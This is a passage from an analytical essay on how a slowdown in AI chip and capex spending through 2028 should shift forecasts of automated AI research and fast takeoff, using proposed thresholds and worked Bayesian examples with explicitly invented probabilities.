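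The clearest effect of a slowdown would be to delay the fast scenarios. If chip spending levelled off in 2027 and 2028, the leading labs would probably end 2028 eight to ten months behind where they would otherwise have been. A forecaster who expected automated research in 2028 might have to move that date to 2029, but could keep the rest of the scenario.

The speed of a takeoff is a separate matter. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks the key question is whether AI's self-improvement would speed up even with a fixed amount of compute. A severe slowdown could help answer that. The case for a software-only explosion would become much stronger if a lab's software kept improving faster and faster after its chips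 stopped increasing, and weaker if software progress faded.

Spending figures also can't show whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. People who expect slow progress often argue that an AI could surpass every human AI researcher and still lack the data to master other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this plausible and points out that METR's report covers only AI research.

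### What would count as a slowdown?

People on both sides should agree on thresholds before the results are in. Otherwise, one side could call 20% growth a boom and the other could call it a collapse. These thresholds are a suggestion, based on figures from earlier sections:

| Measure | 2026 | Growth continues | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought during 2028 | About 33M H100e | 90M or more | 60M or fewer |
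| Capex of the four hyperscalers in 2028 | $720B to $740B | $1.2T or more | $800B or less |
| Leading lab's compute at the end of 2028 | About 7M H100e | 28M or more | 16M or less |

Anything between the last two columns would be inconclusive.

By Dean's numbers, factories would make about 100 million H100e in 2028, so 90 million would be close to the fast path. If chip spending stayed at its 2026 level and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, companies would buy about 56 million. If compute per dollar instead grew 1.49x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, they would buy about 73 million, which is inconclusive. Capex is therefore a useful second measure. It would reach $1.2 trillion in 2028 if it grew about 28% a year from 2026, while $800 billion would be only about 10% more than in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

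The lab thresholds correspond to growth of 2x and 1.5x a year. Both are far below the recent 4x because the labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips. If anything below 4x counted as a slowdown, a slowdown would be almost certain and the test would be useless. A lab could also keep growing 2x a year while the industry's spending was flat, so it would be fair to declare a slowdown only if chip purchases and capex were both in the last column. Lab compute would then show whether the slowdown had reached the developers who matter most for a takeoff.

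The largest training run is a poor measure for this test. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that developers have lengthened their runs by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around 2027. Training compute that had been growing 4.5x a year would then grow only 3.2x a year, even if labs kept adding chips as fast as before.

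*Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a LessWrong post, projects that pretraining compute will rise from 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2×10^28 in 2028. Even with that growth of almost 4x a year, the largest run would not reach the size Dean expected for March 2027 until 2028. The post also projects that developers will have less than a quarter of the training data a 2028 model would need. So the largest runs could disappoint even if companies spent as much as planned.

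### How much should a slowdown change someone's mind?

Suppose someone is evenly split between two views. On the fast view, present methods can automate AI research, and superintelligence would follow within two years. On the slow view, at least one of those claims is false. A slowdown is less likely on the fast view, because AI close to automating research should already be earning a lot of money.

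All the probabilities in this example are invented. The chance of a slowdown by the end of 2028 is 0.2 on the fast view and 0.5 on the slow view. The example uses 200 possible futures, 100 for each view.

| | Futures where the fast view is true | Futures where the slow view is true | Chance of the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 20 | 50 | 20/70 = 29% |
| No slowdown | 80 | 50 | 80/130 = 62% |

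A slowdown would lower the probability that the fast view is right from 50% to 29%, and continued growth would raise it to 62%. Weighted by the 35% chance of a slowdown and the 65% chance of continued growth, these two figures average about 50%, as they must to match the starting probability. So a skeptic who counts a slowdown as evidence against the fast view has to count continued growth as evidence for it.

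With these numbers, a slowdown wouldn't settle the argument. Someone who began 80% confident in the fast view would still be 62% confident afterward, and someone who began at 20% would fall to 9%.

### The timing problem

Companies will report their spending for the last quarter of 2028 in early 2029, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, people could observe a takeoff directly long before those reports come out. The takeoff would probably also change spending, because investors would rush to buy more chips or governments would step in. Spending through 2028 is therefore a more useful test for forecasts of a takeoff in 2029 or later.

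If no takeoff has begun by the end of 2028, that will be evidence against the fast view. Suppose a takeoff starts by then in 48 of the 80 futures where the fast view is true and spending keeps growing, and in none of the futures where the slow view is true. If spending has grown but no takeoff has begun, 32 fast futures and 50 slow ones remain, so the chance of the fast view is 39%. The fast view would then be less likely than it was at the start, even though spending had kept growing.

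Suppose a takeoff also begins in 8 of the 20 fast futures with a slowdown. If spending has slowed and no takeoff has begun, 12 fast futures and 50 slow ones remain, so 19% of the remaining futures are fast. Spending still matters in this example, but whether a takeoff has started is stronger evidence for anyone who can observe it.

### Why the cause matters

The 29% figure applies to a slowdown with an unknown cause. The next table divides the same 20 fast and 50 slow futures by cause, again with invented numbers.

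| Cause | Likely signs | What it would show | Fast and slow futures | Chance of the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak returns from AI | Labs miss revenue targets and chip rents fall | AI is less useful than investors expected, or is spreading more slowly | 3 and 30 | 9% |
| Credit crisis | Interest rates jump while customers keep paying | Investors misjudged the risk or the timing | 4 and 8 | 33% |
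| Power or chip limits | Rents rise and customers wait for capacity | Factories or grids can't keep up | 7 and 7 | 50% |
| War | Supplies of chips or energy suddenly stop | Nothing about AI methods | 2 and 2 | 50% |
| Deliberate restraint | Labs hold back although they have money and chips | Developers or governments think AI is becoming dangerous | 4 and 3 | 57% |

Weak returns cause the slowdown in 30 of the 50 slow futures that have one, so an unexplained slowdown counts against the fast view. If the cause turns out to be a war or a power shortage, the slowdown is much weaker evidence. The forecast behind *AI 2027* already includes slower growth in chip production after 2027, so that change can hardly refute the scenario.

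Causes can also overlap. A credit crisis might begin because a large lab missed its revenue targets, which would make it mostly a case of weak returns. The order of events would help separate the two causes. If lenders pulled back after a crash in government bonds while AI revenue kept growing, the crisis would be weak evidence about AI. It would be much stronger evidence if revenue stalled before loans became expensive.

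Even weak returns are ambiguous evidence, because customers can be slow to adopt a technology that works. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner expected that companies would have to do a lot of tedious work to get value from AI models less capable than a drop-in remote worker. By the time they finished, the AI remote worker might already exist and be much easier to use. Revenue could therefore look disappointing until shortly before it jumped.

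A frontier lab can also use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. If revenue disappointed while AI kept speeding up research inside the labs, 9% would be too low. If revenue and the research speedup both stalled, that would be strong evidence against the fast view.

### Deliberate pacing

Deliberate restraint became a realistic possibility in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for developers to improve AI more slowly. His first concern was how quickly AI had advanced since about the summer. He wanted to give work on preventing harm time to catch up, and he expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown.

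Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has already taken some small steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. If such models came every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12%, and probably less,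 because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

A slowdown caused by such policies would be weak evidence about whether a fast takeoff is feasible. If anything, it would slightly favor the fast view, since developers have more reason to hold back when AI is advancing quickly. But Amodei's alarm is only one person's judgment, and he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for building powerful AI.

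In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the industry shouldn't police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for its IPO when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company may lose less than its rivals if everyone slows down. A company that had run short of money could also present a forced cut as caution. That second suspicion doesn't fit Anthropic well, since its IPO left it with plenty of cash. It would be harder to dismiss for OpenAI, which is struggling to close its funding round and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also welcomed the September proposal.

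Pacing might not show up in spending. Neither of Anthropic's steps requires the company to buy fewer chips. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, labs would move compute from research to customers, a shift that capex alone would not reveal. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Larsen and Dean also want labs to log how they use their chips and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. These records would help show whether a lab was choosing to hold back or was failing and having trouble paying for its chips. A lab that was holding back would have plenty of chips but use fewer of them for capabilities research.

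### Would a miss mean a long wait?

Aschenbrenner gives a reason to think a slowdown would do more than delay AGI by a few months. In an addendum to the same chapter, titled "It's this decade or bust", he argues that forecasts should start from uncertainty about how much effective compute AGI needs, rather than about the year it arrives. AI developers are multiplying effective compute much faster in the 2020s than they can afterward, so the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is highest while that growth lasts.

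He expects growth to slow because much of it comes from gains that companies can make only once. They can raise the cost of a training cluster from millions of dollars to $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers have gained a great deal from AI-specific chips and less precise arithmetic, but they can't repeat most of those gains. Software progress should also slow once most of the best researchers work on AI, though he is least sure about this.

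Suppose the effective compute needed to automate AI research is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude (tenfold increases). Aschenbrenner expected about five orders of magnitude of growth in four years, or 1.25 a year. The table starts at the end of 2026 and compares that rate with one that falls to 0.4 a year after 2028.

| Chance of automated research | Fast growth continues | Growth slows after 2028 |
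|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 33% |
| By the end of 2034 | 100% | 49% |

In this example, slower growth moves the date by which AI has an even chance of having automated research from the end of 2030 to early 2035. If AI hasn't automated research by the end of 2028, that date becomes the end of 2031 with fast growth and 2038 with slow growth. Automation remains possible throughout the slowdown, but most of a decade could pass before it happens.

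The post-2028 slowdown that Nesov describes implies a similarly long wait, but he didn't particularly expect that slowdown, since he thought AI might become valuable enough for spending to keep rising. *The case for AGI by 2030* similarly argues that either AI soon becomes able to speed up its own development or progress will probably slow significantly. It predicts that the main causes of progress will last until 2028 and perhaps until 2032.

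AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, usually responds to slower compute growth by moving its forecast dates later. But its forecasts also allow for a long wait. When a reader asked whether another year of data would make the group more certain, it replied that evidence for later dates might make it less certain. Compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about what AI needs covers a longer period.

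The two sides disagree mainly about how close automation is. If it needs one more order of magnitude of effective compute, labs could reach it in less than a year at the fast rate and in 2.5 years at the slow one. If it needs five, they would take 4 years at the fast rate and 12.5 at the slow one. METR's findings suggest that automation is closer than the even spread in the example implies. They also suggest that software progress may not slow as much as Aschenbrenner expected, because AI now does part of the research.

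### Slow adoption, whatever companies spend

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that spending is the main constraint. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organizations need time to adopt a technology, however capable it is.

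Narayanan and Kapoor explained where they differ from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in a joint November 2025 essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five thought AI could soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks. But Narayanan and Kapoor considered those benchmarks poor measures of real work, and they expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do ("strong AGI") would have to learn from experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

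On this view, a spending slowdown isn't especially informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor could be right whether or not one happens. Slow adoption could cause a slowdown by keeping revenue low. But companies could also keep spending heavily for years, produce much better models and still change the economy only gradually.

Proponents of the normal-technology view say it will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they expect outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence even then. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims of slow adoption and speed limits on progress.

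The joint essay began with a workshop in July 2025, where several of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They all expected strong AGI in 2029 or later, though only barely in the case of the *AI 2027* authors. If neither side expected a takeoff before 2029, a spending test at the end of 2028 could do little to distinguish their views. The AI Futures Project has since moved to much earlier dates because of METR's report, so the two sides now disagree about events that people will be able to check within about a year.

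### When is postponement an excuse?

A slowdown in spending would be a convenient reason to postpone the scenario in *AI 2027*, but a forecast that is postponed every time it misses its date can never fail.

The record so far doesn't suggest that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only move their dates later. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, according to Asterisk. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates for automated coding earlier, and the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues began, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A forecaster who only postponed would probably be ignoring evidence, because an unbiased forecast should sometimes move earlier.

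The scenario also made detailed predictions that could be proved wrong, and several were. It predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's grading. It also predicted that China would bring its leading AI projects together by mid-2026, but in August the AI Futures Project judged that this apparently hadn't happened.

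The group's broader forecasts are harder to check. Since August, they have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the group admitted that some members had assumed there would be none. Under the new condition, the forecasts no longer cover a slowdown that governments impose. They may not cover a credit crisis either, since a lab that can't borrow isn't facing a technical limit, but this is less clear. If any shortage of money could void the forecasts, the group could excuse almost any miss.

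The forecasters could avoid this problem by publishing a date for each rate of compute growth in advance. The delay estimates in earlier sections are enough for a rough version. Suppose AI would automate AI research at the end of 2027 if compute grew normally, but chip spending levels off at the start of that year. The leading labs would then progress at 57% to 67% of their normal speed, so 12 months of progress would take 18 to 21 months. Automation would arrive between mid-2028 and the autumn of 2028.

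A six-week pause in training would delay the fast scenarios by about six weeks. If AI hadn't automated research by the end of 2028, neither flat spending nor a short pause could explain the missed forecast. Forecasters who then moved the date to the 2030s would have to admit they had misjudged something other than spending, such as how much compute it takes to automate research or how well AI does real research.

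They could still believe that present methods will eventually work, because no single missed date can refute that. But the belief should weaken each time labs multiply their effective compute without automating research. In the example with ten orders of magnitude, each one that labs get through without automating research rules out a tenth of the original possibilities, whether it takes them ten months or two and a half years.
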